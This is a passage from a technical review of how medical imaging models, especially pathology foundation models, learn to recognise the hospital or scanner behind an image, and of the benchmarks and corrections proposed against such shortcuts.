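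The signature did affect one practical use of the features. A pathologist with a puzzling slide may search an archive for similar cases, using a program that compares features. The researchers tested this with 40 prostate cancer slides, ten of them from the University of Pittsburgh, and retrieved the five slides most similar to each of those ten. By chance, about 12 of the 50 results would have come from Pittsburgh, but 43 did. Although some of Pittsburgh's tumours may really resemble one another, a pathologist looking for similar disease would probably often get slides from the same laboratory instead.

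### Training and correcting against the hospital

Preserved-site folds give a more realistic estimate of a model's performance but don't stop the model from learning to recognise the hospital. Dehkharghanian's group also tried to prevent this during training. They trained a network to give similar features to similar slides, but never matched a slide with one from the same hospital. A hospital classifier's accuracy on the resulting features fell from 73% to 41% for lung slides and from 68% to 43% for brain slides.

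In *Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning applications*, Murchan, Ó Broin and colleagues (2024) instead corrected features after training, using ComBat, which brain researchers apply to measurements from several scanners. The features came from three pretrained networks for colon and stomach cancer slides. Before the correction, models identified the hospital with an AUC above 0.95, and Macenko's stain normalisation made little difference. After ComBat, the AUC was no better than chance in five of the six combinations of network and cancer. In the sixth, colon slides with a network pretrained on photographs, it was still 0.887.

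With one of the networks trained on tissue, the AUC for predicting the patient's race from colon slides fell from 0.835 to 0.471. The AUC barely changed for microsatellite instability, from 0.667 to 0.669, and rose from 0.728 to 0.741 for BRAF mutations. These results agree well with those from preserved-site folds, except that ancestry in colorectal cancer remained predictable with those folds.

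Unlike Wachinger's team, Murchan and colleagues did not give ComBat any patient characteristics to preserve, so part of the fall for race could come from ComBat removing real differences between patients.

They also tested the corrected features on 104 patients from another collection. The AUC rose from 0.622 to 0.691 for BRAF, but fell from 0.853 to 0.815 for microsatellite instability and from 0.603 to 0.522 for mutations in the gene KRAS. Each figure was uncertain by at least 0.11 either way, so the correction had no clear benefit on new slides.

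## Hospital signatures in pathology foundation models

KimiaNet learned from slides with cancer labels, but developers of pathology software now usually start from a foundation model pretrained on unlabelled patches. The largest of these models have more than a billion parameters and learned from millions of slides. Training on such varied slides might have made them insensitive to differences between laboratories.

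The way these models learn gives some reason for doubt. In a common method, the program takes two crops of the same patch, alters their colours slightly and trains the network to give both crops similar features. Both crops share the slide's stain and the scanner's texture, so features that describe the laboratory can serve this goal as well as features that describe the cells. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) gives a similar explanation, that this kind of training rewards features for capturing any recurring structure in the data, technical or biological.

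### Ten models and five hospitals

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tests how strongly ten public foundation models represent the hospital. The test used TCGA slides of five cancers (breast, colon, liver, lung squamous and stomach) from five contributors that had each supplied several of these cancers. Slides existed for 20 of the 25 combinations of cancer and contributor. Ten patches were taken from each of ten slides per combination, for a total of 2,000 patches.

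They then trained simple classifiers on each model's features. Logistic regression on Phikon-v2's features correctly identified the hospital for 99.3% of patches and the cancer type for 83%. The figures were 95.7% and 78.6% with Virchow2, and 93.4% and 71.1% with Prov-GigaPath. Always guessing the most common class would have been correct for at most 25% of patches in either task.

The comparison somewhat favours the hospital, because every patch carries the laboratory's stain but some may contain too little distinctive tissue to reveal the organ. High accuracy in identifying the hospital also doesn't show that pretraining put the signature into the features, since Rahbar's untrained networks identified the site of brain scans just as well.

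De Jong's team noticed that models whose features predicted the hospital more accurately also tended to predict the cancer type more accurately, and they wondered whether the hospital was helping with the cancer type. It cannot have helped much here, because always guessing one of the cancers that a patch's hospital had supplied would be right for 25% of patches, no more often than always guessing breast cancer. The correlation may simply arise because richer features describe both the tissue and the laboratory better.

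### Counting neighbours

A network's features place each patch at a point in space, and patches with similar features lie close together. De Jong and colleagues used this to compare the influence of the hospital with that of the disease. For every patch, they found the 50 nearest patches and calculated

robustness index = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same hospital)

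after adding up each count over all 2,000 patches.

For example, the ten nearest neighbours of a breast cancer patch from Eastgate might be these:

| Neighbour | Number | Same cancer type | Same hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast, Eastgate | 4 | yes | yes |
| Breast, Westbrook | 1 | yes | no |
| Colon, Eastgate | 4 | no | yes |
| Colon, Westbrook | 1 | no | no |

Five neighbours share the cancer type and eight share the hospital, so the index is 5/8, or about 0.63. An index of 1 means cancer type and hospital influence the neighbourhood equally. If the features reflected only the hospital, all neighbours would come from the same hospital and about a quarter would share the cancer type, because each hospital supplied four types on average. The index would then be about 1/4. Features that reflected only the cancer type would give an index of about 4.

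All ten models had an index close to 1. Phikon-v2 had the lowest, at 0.74, compared with 0.84 for its predecessor, Phikon. UNI had 0.88 and its successor, UNI2-h, had 0.93. Only Virchow2 exceeded 1, at 1.2. In the other nine models, the hospital influenced how close images were to each other more than the cancer type did, even among the 200 nearest neighbours.

Neighbours that share both the cancer type and the hospital move this index towards 1, because they add equally to its numerator and denominator. If the Eastgate patch had 34 such neighbours instead of four, with its other neighbours unchanged, the index would rise from 0.63 to 35/38, or 0.92. The formula does not exclude patches from the same slide, which always share both. The narrow range of scores may therefore understate how much the models differ.

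### Wrong diagnoses from the same hospital

An index near 1 does not show that the hospital causes mistakes. To look for a connection, de Jong's team used a classifier that gives each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours. For each wrong answer, they could see which neighbours had led to it. They called a neighbour of the wrong cancer type from the same hospital as the patch a "same-center confounder".

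This analysis covered only breast and colon cancer, for which all five hospitals had supplied images. If the hospital had no influence on the features, about one in five of the misleading neighbours would come from the patch's own hospital. The share was higher for every model. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the patch's own hospital.

The hospital therefore affected which wrong neighbours lay near a patch, but some patches might have been misdiagnosed even without its influence. A patch of ambiguous tissue, for example, might lie near the boundary between breast and colon regardless of its stain. If the features also cluster by hospital, the patch's misleading neighbours would come from its own hospital even though the tissue caused the error.

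A classifier that weighs the features might learn to ignore the ones that describe the hospital. De Jong's team tested logistic regression for this reason and found that it more often misclassified the patches that the neighbour method had got wrong because of the hospital. Ambiguous patches would produce the same pattern, so this is only weak evidence that hospital features caused the regression's errors.

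### PathoROB

In June 2026, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues published a larger benchmark, PathoROB, in *Nature Communications*. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind part of the work, it contains about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres and covers 28 biological classes, such as tumour and normal tissue. The team tested 20 foundation models and could identify the hospital a patch came from with 88% to 98% accuracy, using the models' features.

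The researchers also showed that one classifier had learned to associate a particular hospital with healthy tissue. It confidently classified a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal.

An internal test might not reveal such an error. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies that adapted foundation models to medical images and could confirm an independent external test in only 24.5% of them.

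PathoROB also has a robustness index, but it works differently from the 2025 one. It ignores neighbours that match the patch in both respects or in neither, since they do not show whether the disease or the hospital brought them close. The score is

robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

where SO is the number of neighbours with the same biological class but another hospital, and OS is the number with another class but the same hospital. Both are totals over all patches. The score runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means that the two kinds of neighbour are equally common.

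In the Eastgate example, one neighbour is breast tissue from Westbrook and four are colon tissue from Eastgate, so the score is 1/5, or 0.2. It would still be 0.2 with 34 breast neighbours from Eastgate. Converting one index into the other requires knowing how many neighbours matched in both respects. Phikon-v2 scores 0.74 on the 2025 index and about 0.47 on PathoROB, but that difference doesn't show whether the model became better or worse.

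*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a paper on prostate cancer models, reports that scores on an earlier version of PathoROB ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. Models with more training data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.692), so larger training sets seem to help without solving the problem. BIFOLD adds that models trained on images and written reports also did well, perhaps because the reports describe the disease and not the stain.

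The PathoROB study also tested corrections to the slides' colours and the models' features after pretraining. The corrections reduced the errors substantially, but even combining them did not eliminate the drops in performance between hospitals.

### A margin for every patch

A single score per model can hide the patches on which the model does worst. In July 2026, Grisi and colleagues showed that PathoROB's index also leaves out many patches. They looked at the 11 nearest neighbours of each patch in one of its datasets, which has 20,400 lymph node patches from breast cancer patients. Most of these neighbours had the same tissue type and hospital as the patch, so the index excludes them. Depending on the model, only 10% to 46% of patches had any neighbour that counted, so each model's score described a different subset of the data.

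Grisi's team proposed a score for every patch instead. The program searches outward until it has found the five nearest patches with the same tissue type from other hospitals, and the five nearest with another tissue type from the same hospital. The margin is

margin = (dₒₛ − dₛₒ) / (dₒₛ + dₛₒ)

where dₛₒ is the average distance to the patches that share only the tissue type, and dₒₛ the average distance to those that share only the hospital. If the right tissue from other hospitals lies at an average distance of 0.3 and the wrong tissue from the same hospital at 0.2, the margin is −0.1/0.5, or −0.2. A negative margin means that the hospital outweighs the biology for that patch.

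The table shows results for seven of the 21 models tested on the lymph node patches. The accuracies are averaged over the classes and come from classifiers that use the nearest neighbours of each patch.

| Model | Tissue type correct | Hospital correct | Median margin | Patches with a margin of 0 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.20 | 22.5% |
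| GenBio-PathFM | 98.3% | 92.7% | 0.19 | 9.2% |
| DINOv2-B (trained on everyday photographs) | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.05 | 34.5% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | −0.44 | 99.3% |

CONCH and Hibou-L identified the tissue equally well, but their margins differed greatly. With Hibou-L, nearly every patch was closer to patches of the wrong tissue from its own hospital than to patches of the right tissue from other hospitals. The classifier still succeeded because a patch's nearest neighbours usually shared both its tissue and its hospital. Patches from a new hospital would have no such neighbours, so Hibou-L's 97.1% might not hold there.

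Comparing the pathology models with DINOv2-B, which was trained on photographs, tests whether pathology pretraining removes the hospital signature. Eight of the 20 pathology models had a higher median margin than DINOv2-B, one had the same margin, and 11 had a lower one. Pretraining on slides often strengthened the signature. However, every pathology model identified tissue type more accurately than DINOv2-B, so developers would gain little by going back to it.

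Every pathology model also had a group of patches on which the hospital dominated. The worst tenth of patches had a negative average margin in all 20 models, on the lymph nodes and on two other PathoROB datasets with higher typical margins. Virchow2 and CONCH had the same median margin, but CONCH had nearly twice as many patches with margins at or below zero.

The researchers then tested whether the margins predict trouble in a later diagnostic model. They trained simple classifiers on data in which the hospital predicted the diagnosis more and more strongly, using a procedure from PathoROB. A standard statistic, Cramér's V, measures the strength of this link:

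V = √(χ² / (M × L))

M is the number of training images, and L is one less than the number of classes or the number of hospitals, whichever is smaller. To compute χ², the program compares the actual number of images for each pairing of class and hospital with the number expected if class and hospital were unrelated. It squares the difference, divides it by the expected number and adds up the results for all pairings.

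Suppose Eastgate supplies 75 of 100 malignant images and 25 of 100 normal ones, and Westbrook supplies the rest. If hospital and diagnosis were unrelated, each combination would have 50 images, so χ² is 4 × 25²/50 = 50 and V is √(50/200) = 0.5. In balanced data like these, V equals p − q in the formula for the AUC from the hospital alone, so that AUC is 0.75.

Models with higher median margins lost less accuracy as V rose. The rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.93 across the three datasets when the test images came from hospitals used in training, and 0.64 to 0.85 when they came from other hospitals. The PathoROB index predicted the losses within the training hospitals about as well. A simpler measure, how accurately a classifier could name the hospital, also did about as well, at least for ranking the models by their margins (a correlation of −0.94). Unlike these two measures, the margin identifies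 the individual patches at risk, but Grisi's team has not yet used it to investigate failures within a single model. The margin works only for differences that someone has recorded, such as the hospital, so it would miss an unrecorded change of stain supplier.

### Fine-tuning against the signature

In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (July 2026), Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues trained ten existing models further to make their features less sensitive to scanners and stains. The PathoROB index, averaged over three datasets and all ten models, rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and it rose for every model.

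For Phikon-v2, they also clustered the lymph node patches by their features alone and compared the clusters with the hospital and the presence of tumour. Their measure of agreement is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. Fine-tuning lowered agreement with the hospital from 0.46 to 0.01 and raised agreement with the presence of tumour from 0.00 to 0.67. The fine-tuning had used no images from these five Dutch hospitals, so the change carried over to new hospitals.

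Before the fine-tuning, the three hospitals with the same scanner model formed one cluster, while the two with other scanners each formed their own. The scanner may therefore have contributed more to the signature here than the staining, although those three hospitals could also have had similar stains.

The tuned models did slightly better overall on other tasks, even though making the features less sensitive to the hospital could have erased useful detail about the tissue. For example, their average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411.

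The hospital signature remained. The older model Phikon's index rose only from 0.011 to 0.244 on the lymph node patches, so about three quarters of its informative neighbours still shared the hospital and not the tissue. A model's features can still reveal the hospital even when its index is high. Virchow2 scored 0.81 on these patches in the tests by Grisi and colleagues, but the hospital could still be identified from its features 95.7% of the time.

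*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that, as of September 2026, Filiot's team had not published its training method, so outsiders could not reproduce it or apply it to other models. The paper describes an alternative, SPECTRA, which has public code and uses PLISM, a dataset of the same tissue stained and scanned in many ways.

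At each step, the SPECTRA program picks two combinations of stain and scanner and 900 places in the tissue. For each patch in one combination, the network must find the patch from the same place among the 900 patches in the other. All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so the signature can't help and the network has to use the tissue. Apart from some extra weights for similar tissue, the loss for one patch is

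−log [exp(s / 0.07) / Σ exp(sⱼ / 0.07)]

where s is the similarity between the patch and its correct match, and the sum runs over all the candidates' similarities sⱼ. If the correct match has a similarity of 0.8 and the only rival has 0.7, the fraction in brackets is 0.81. It rises to 0.99 if training pushes the rival down to 0.5. The program trains small added components with fewer than 5% as many parameters as the network.

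The two methods brought the models they shared to similar scores on PathoROB.

| Model | Index before | After fine-tuning by Filiot and colleagues | After SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.80 to 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

SPECTRA raised the PathoROB index of all seven models tested, by between 0.048 and 0.366. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the developers also used the index to choose which version of each tuned model to keep. A separate test supports the gains. The developers held back two scanners and three stains from training, then had the models match patches of the same tissue across conditions that included them. Across scanners, the models picked the correct match from 256 candidates 75% to 98% of the time before tuning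 and more than 99% afterwards. Across stains, the range rose from 56–83% to 88–93%, so staining differences remain harder to remove. The test used the same tissue as training, which makes it easier than a test on images from a new hospital.

On the TCGA patches, SPECTRA also lowered the share of each patch's neighbours that belonged to its own class, by 0.010 to 0.030 for every model. This may be because the training pushes apart patches from different places even when they show the same type of tissue. Classification accuracy averaged over the three PathoROB datasets hardly changed (between −0.005 and +0.003), but the probabilities that some tuned models gave for their answers became less reliable.

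### An adversary between features and diagnosis

Developers who cannot retrain a foundation model can add a small network that filters its features. Zhang and Luber (2025), in *Adversarial Hospital-Invariant Feature Learning for WSI Patch Classification*, trained such a projection network against an adversary, as Janizek and colleagues had done to hide the view of a radiograph. The network turns the frozen features into a shorter list of numbers, from which one classifier predicts the disease and another predicts the hospital. During training, a "gradient reversal layer" flips the sign of the hospital classifier's corrections before they reach the projection network, which therefore learns to make the hospital harder to recognise.

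The method was tested on breast cancer slides from the four largest TCGA contributors, with 20 slides from each hospital. To reduce differences between the patients, all the slides came from white women aged 60 to 79. The task was to separate the two main types of breast cancer.

For the model UNI, the adversary lowered the AUC for recognising the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for the disease fell from 0.982 to 0.961. The disease score varied enough between test folds that this fall could be chance for one model. But the disease AUC also fell for all eight other pathology models in the comparison, by 0.001 to 0.019, which suggests a small real cost. (The comparison leaves out CONCH, which had helped select the patches.)

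A later conference paper by Zhang (2026), *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, reports that the method maintains or improves disease classification performance, particularly at hospitals it was not trained on.

It is unclear how much of the signature remains. The hospital AUC for Phikon-v2 was still 0.763 after the training. For another model, MUSK, it was exactly 0.5000 in every fold, as though the hospital classifier had given every patch the same answer. The AUC of a classifier that has stopped working is weak evidence of what the features contain. After ComBat, a nonlinear classifier recovered the site of brain scans that a linear one had missed, so a stricter check would be to train several new classifiers on the projected features.

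Zhang and Luber also kept only the patches for which CONCH's prediction matched the slide's diagnosis with at least 80% confidence. This made the disease easy to recognise, so it is unknown how much diagnostic accuracy the projection would lose on less typical tissue. The projection has to be trained again for each diagnostic task, with both disease and hospital labels, whereas a fine-tuned foundation model can be used for many tasks.

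The same experiment included ResNet-50, which was trained on photographs. Its features gave a hospital AUC of 0.831, lower than the AUCs of nine of the ten pathology models. ResNet-50 was again worse than all ten at recognising the disease.

### From patches to whole slides

Diagnosing a whole slide requires combining thousands of patches, which might average out the hospital's influence. It might equally strengthen that influence, because nearly every patch carries the same signature. In September 2026, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues tested this in *Do Center Biases Propagate?* with six foundation models and four sets of skin, breast and lung slides, each set from two hospitals. They deliberately did not correct the stain.

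For each slide, a trained aggregator combines the features of all the patches into one list, and a classifier makes the diagnosis from that list. The researchers used training sets with the same number of slides but five levels of association between hospital and diagnosis, from a Cramér's V of 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). They always tested on a set with a V of 0, so a model that relied on the hospital would lose accuracy as V rose in training.

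Accuracy fell as V rose across the models and datasets, so the hospital's signature affects whole-slide predictions. CONCH and KEEP, another model that learned from images and text, held up well on breast cancer even at high V, while most other combinations of model and dataset deteriorated substantially. The features of these two models also clustered least by hospital. The team measured this clustering partly with an index introduced by Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025) in *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*. That index had a correlation of 0.89 with the 2025 robustness index.

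Of the two aggregators tested, the simpler one, which gives each patch a weight and adds up the weighted features, did better on average for five of the six models, though by only 1.18 points.

Carretero and colleagues summarised each model by the area under the curve of balanced accuracy against V. This score combines how accurate a model is with how well its accuracy holds up as V rises. A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 88%, 84%, 76% and finally 50% scores 79.5, the same as one that stays at 79.5%. KEEP has robust features, but with the simpler aggregator it scored only 54.8 on one set of lymph node slides, close to the 50 expected from guessing. The hospital's influence probably cannot explain all of that low score.

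The team also applied ComBat to the features. It lowered the score in 34 of 48 combinations of model, aggregator and dataset, and by 0.63 points on average. It helped in nine of 12 combinations on the lymph nodes but in only one of 12 on TCGA breast cancer, where KEEP lost 8.5 points with the simpler aggregator. When nearly all the slides of one diagnosis come from one hospital, ComBat cannot easily distinguish hospital effects from disease effects, and may remove both. The breast cancer set had only 39 slides of the rarer type, so some of the differences between models on that set may be due to chance. Murchan and colleagues had earlier found that ComBat was very effective at hiding the hospital but had no clear benefit on slides from a new collection.

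## What recognising the source shows about a diagnostic model

In a study of pathology foundation models, De Jong's team found that a simple classifier could identify the hospital from a model's features. Carretero's team found that such models' diagnoses became less accurate as the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training data grew stronger. Only Carretero's result concerns diagnosis. Studies of radiographs, mammograms and brain scans differ in the same way, and it is easy to read more into some of them than the researchers tested.

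### Four claims about the source

Researchers make four claims about an image's source. The later ones in this list reveal more about a diagnostic model.

1. The source is decodable from the image. A source classifier that succeeds on new patients shows this.
2. The source is decodable from the diagnostic model's features. To show this, researchers train a probe on the frozen model.
3. The source and the label are linked in the training data. A table of counts shows this without any network.
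4. The model's output changes when someone changes the source cue in the image, or breaks its link with the label. This is reliance.

A model calculates its features from the image, so any source that can be identified from the features can also be identified from the image. The reverse need not be true, because a network can discard information, although even Rahbar's untrained networks kept enough to identify the site. Any correlation between the source and the label exists in the dataset whether or not the network uses it. It matters because using the source can reduce the training error.

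A model can also depend on the source when the source and the label are not linked in the training data. A random forest trained to recognise sex from UK Biobank scans did worse on Cam-CAN scans, although recognising the scanner had never helped it. Such a model is fragile but has not learned a shortcut. Changing a cue in the image can expose either problem, while changing the link between source and label in the training data tests specifically for a shortcut.

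The table shows how far each of the main cases got.

| Case | Decodable from image | Decodable from model's features | Linked with label | Evidence of reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia and hospital (Zech and colleagues) | Yes | Not tested | Yes | Strong: internal performance followed the prevalence set for each hospital |
| Chest conditions and hospital (Compton and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Moderate: accuracy mostly shifted as guessing from the hospital would predict |
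| Pneumonia and view (Janizek and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, even from the score | Yes | Fairly strong: hiding the view hurt performance at home and helped it elsewhere |
| Hip fracture and scanner (Badgeley and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong for patient and process variables together, but not for the scanner alone |
| COVID-19 and image collection (Maguolo and Nanni; DeGrave, Janizek and Lee) | Yes | Not tested | Completely, in the worst datasets | Strong: swapping printed text changed the output |
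| Diet and clinical centre, knee (Hill, Koback and Schilling) | Yes | Not tested | Probably | Indirect: the network used something unrelated to the joint |
| Suspicious mammograms and collection (Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak: dilution could explain the harm |
| Sex and study, brain MRI (Glocker and Robinson's team) | Yes | Not tested | Set by the researchers | Strong: accuracy rose when the study predicted sex |
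| Autism and site, brain MRI (Rahbar) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Tumour outcomes and hospital (Howard and colleagues) | Yes | Not tested | Yes, for many outcomes | Strong overall: most scores fell when the hospitals were kept apart |
| Cancer type and hospital (Dehkharghanian and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Slide diagnosis and hospital (Carretero and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Set by the researchers | Strong: accuracy fell as the link grew |

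In every case, the source could be identified from the image, but only about half the cases gave strong evidence that the model relied on it. In the brain MRI study of sex and in Carretero's study, the researchers created the link between source and label. Those experiments show that a model will use the source when it helps predict the label in the training data, but not how often it does so in ordinary training data. Zech and colleagues also set the prevalence of pneumonia in their five cohorts, but the hospital predicted pneumonia even better in their original data.

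Later papers sometimes overstate these results or cite a study for something other than its main finding. Banerjee and colleagues write that software diagnoses pneumonia by using the markers on portable radiographs, and cite Zech's study, which raised this as a possibility but did not test it. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026), a paper on software for detecting shortcuts, cites Badgeley's hip study as showing that the model of scanner strongly predicts fracture labels. That is a claim about the data, whereas the study's main finding came from changing the test set. *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a review of bias in medical AI, describes pneumonia models that made predictions by learning where the radiographs came from. The results from the five cohorts support this but do not show that the models ignored the lungs.

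### How the hospital affects both image and label

A hospital's images can look distinctive because of its equipment or its patients. Eastgate's machine and settings give every radiograph a certain texture, whoever the patient is. Eastgate also treats sicker and perhaps older patients, whose lungs, hearts and bones look different on any machine.

The hospital also affects the label through its patients, who have pneumonia more often than patients elsewhere. Its labelling rules can affect the label directly, for example by counting suspected pneumonia as positive when another hospital's rules would not.

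A diagnostic model should infer the illness from the changes it causes in the lungs, but a model with a shortcut uses the image's texture to identify the hospital, then predicts the label that is likely there. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) describes the same causal structure with the patient's age in place of the hospital. Age affects both how a chest looks and how likely it is to contain disease, so a model can reach the diagnosis by estimating age.

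With portable radiographs, causation also runs in the other direction, because the illness affects which machine is used and the machine leaves a mark on the image. That mark results from the severity of the illness, not from pneumonia in particular.

These routes explain why each remedy works only partly. Equalising the prevalence of pneumonia between Eastgate and Westbrook leaves the differences in labelling rules and image texture. Harmonisation is meant to reduce the differences in texture, but the patients still differ. Neither remedy removes the link between portable machines and severe illness, which exists within each hospital.

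### From a recognised site to an unreliable diagnosis

Papers on source classifiers often suggest that a network's ability to recognise the site makes diagnoses from the same images suspect. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- A network can recognise the site from the image, so the equipment has left a trace there.
- The site predicts the diagnosis in the training data, so a diagnostic model will learn to use that trace.
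- A model that uses the site will give wrong answers when the link between site and diagnosis changes.
- Therefore the model's diagnoses are unreliable outside the hospitals that trained it.

A network's ability to identify the source of an image doesn't prove that a diagnostic model misuses that information. The network may have recognised the patients rather than the equipment. The diagnostic model may contain information about the source without using it. And the share of sick patients at a hospital is real information, which the model may be right to use.

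### Equipment or patients

A network trained to recognise something about the patient may be recognising the equipment instead. This is the reverse of the difficulty in the mammography and brain MRI studies, where networks trained to recognise the source may have been responding to differences between patients.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally believe they cannot see in an X-ray. On chest radiographs from hospitals outside the training data, the networks' AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98. Predicting race from body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and combining age, sex, disease and body build gave at most 0.65. The networks still predicted race well from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were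 X-rays.

Gichoya and colleagues also tested whether equipment explained how networks could predict race. They trained networks on images from a single type of equipment and from a single hospital location, and these networks could still predict it. They said that in two of their collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, staff had imaged all patients in the same places with the same processes, "presumably independently of race".

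That presumption is doubtful, because one hospital can image its patients in different ways. Sutariya and Petersen (2026) report in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* that a 2024 paper by Lotter in *Nature Communications* found that technical settings such as the view contribute substantially to the recognition of race. According to the title of Lotter's paper, mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias, the tendency to miss disease more often in some groups. In MIMIC-CXR, 60.5% of frontal images are portable front-to-back views, according to *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026). If patients of one race were more often X-rayed in bed, the view would be a clue to race even on a single machine.

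Brightness may be another clue to both a patient's race and the collection an image came from. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether the number of pixels at each grey level reveals race without any anatomy, and Sutariya and Petersen report that it does. Dack could also identify the collection from the mix of brightness values. Exposure settings and body composition both affect brightness, so these experiments cannot show how much each contributes.

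A diagnostic model may have recognised the equipment or the patients. Either may be linked to the diagnosis differently at a new hospital, so the model can go wrong in both cases, but the remedy depends on the cause. Harmonising the images would do little for a model that has learned that one hospital's patients are frail, while collecting images of more varied patients on one machine would not prepare a model for a new scanner.

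Gichoya and colleagues also say that models "appear to make use of this capability" and produce different health outcomes for different races. Their experiments tested only whether models could recognise race. They reached this conclusion by combining their recognition results with performance gaps found in other studies, and they acknowledge that they established no new gaps.

### Information that a model contains but may not use

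In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) explain how a probe can detect information that the model does not use for its predictions.

Suppose a pneumonia detector adds two features to get its score. Images from Eastgate have the values 5 and 3, and images from Westbrook have 3 and 5, so all of them score 8. A probe trained on the same features can use different weights. If it subtracts the second feature from the first, it gets 2 for Eastgate and −2 for Westbrook, which identifies the hospital every time. The hospital affects the detector's output only if it changes the sum.

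Glocker and colleagues tested the probe on four networks, using CheXpert images and race as the target. Probes on the features of a disease detector trained on all patients recognised the three racial groups with AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80. The AUCs were 0.77 to 0.79 for a detector trained only on White patients, which could not have learned to exploit differences between races, and for a network trained on everyday photographs. Even a network with random filters gave 0.67 to 0.75. The probe's success is therefore very weak evidence of what the detector learned in training. Rahbar later found the same for the site of brain scans.

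They call a positive probe a necessary but not sufficient condition for use. They then trained a network to detect disease and recognise race and sex at once. It recognised race much better than the probes had, with an average AUC about 0.17 higher, but detected disease no better than an ordinary detector. In its features, sex varied most along the first principal component, disease along the second, and race along the third and fourth. They found no strong evidence that the disease detectors used race. However, some statistical tests found differences in disease scores between racial groups, and the detectors were still worse at finding fluid around the lungs in Black patients after the team matched the test groups for age and prevalence. The detectors may therefore still make weak use of race.

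Finding the hospital in a model's features matters more for a foundation model, because other developers will train new classifiers on those features. If the hospital predicts the diagnosis in their training data, a new classifier can learn to use it even if no earlier task did, as happened when Tao's team took healthy children and patients with ADHD from different sites. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023) reports larger differences between the sexes and between racial groups in a foundation model's features than in those of a detector trained on CheXpert.

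### Turning the information up and down

Brown and colleagues tested more directly whether a model uses the information it contains, by training many versions that contain different amounts of it. They call this method shortcut testing, or ShorT. Their main example was a model trained on the NIH radiographs to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), with age as the possible shortcut.

The network has one set of final layers that predicts effusion and another that predicts age, and both use the same features. During training, the researchers multiply the corrections that pass from the age layers to the shared features by a number they choose. A positive number makes the features describe age better, and a negative number makes them describe it worse, like the gradient reversal that Zhang and Luber used to hide the hospital. Brown and colleagues trained 125 models, using 25 values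 of this number with five random starts each.

They then froze each model and trained a linear probe to predict age from its features. The average error could lie between about 6.4 years, which a network trained directly on age achieved, and 13.6 years, which comes from guessing the average age every time. They also measured how unevenly each model performed across ages. For this they fitted curves to the share of true cases it caught and the share of false alarms it raised, and averaged the steepness of the two. If this measure is s, performance changes by a factor of about

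e^(s × difference in age)

so 0.02 means a change of about 22% for each decade of age.

If a model uses age as a shortcut, models that encode less age information should perform more evenly across ages. On the original data this relationship was weak but statistically significant, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.22. The team then removed patients from the training data to create an age gap of about 11 years between those with and without effusion, and the correlation grew to 0.67. When they removed patients so that the ages matched, the correlation disappeared.

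Comparing models whose probes predicted age about equally well, with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, isolates the effect of the link. Performance changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in the models trained on the matched data, and by 47% in those trained on the data with the age gap.

The method also showed that a detector for enlarged hearts, trained on CheXpert, used race. In this case some of the fairer models performed as well as the original, so the detector's developers could have removed the shortcut without reducing performance.

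For acne in photographs of skin, Brown and colleagues found no significant shortcut, even though patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average and the model detected acne much less well in older people. This result is less certain than it sounds, because the correlation in their test was 0.18, only slightly weaker than the 0.22 that counted as a shortcut for effusion. The two values fell on opposite sides of the usual threshold for significance. Brown and colleagues say their method detects whether a shortcut is present but does not measure its size. They used it for age and race, but a developer could replace the age layers with layers that predict the scanner.

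### Removing one attribute at a time

Kim and colleagues tested how much classifiers for ten findings, such as an enlarged heart, depended on each of 24 patient attributes, including 20 illnesses from hospital records. They used features from six foundation models on 230,697 MIMIC-CXR images. For each attribute, they subtracted the part of the features that a linear formula could predict from it, then trained a new classifier for each finding. They measured dependence on the attribute by the fall in AUC.

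| Attribute | AUC for recognising it | Average fall in AUC after removing it |
|---|---|---|
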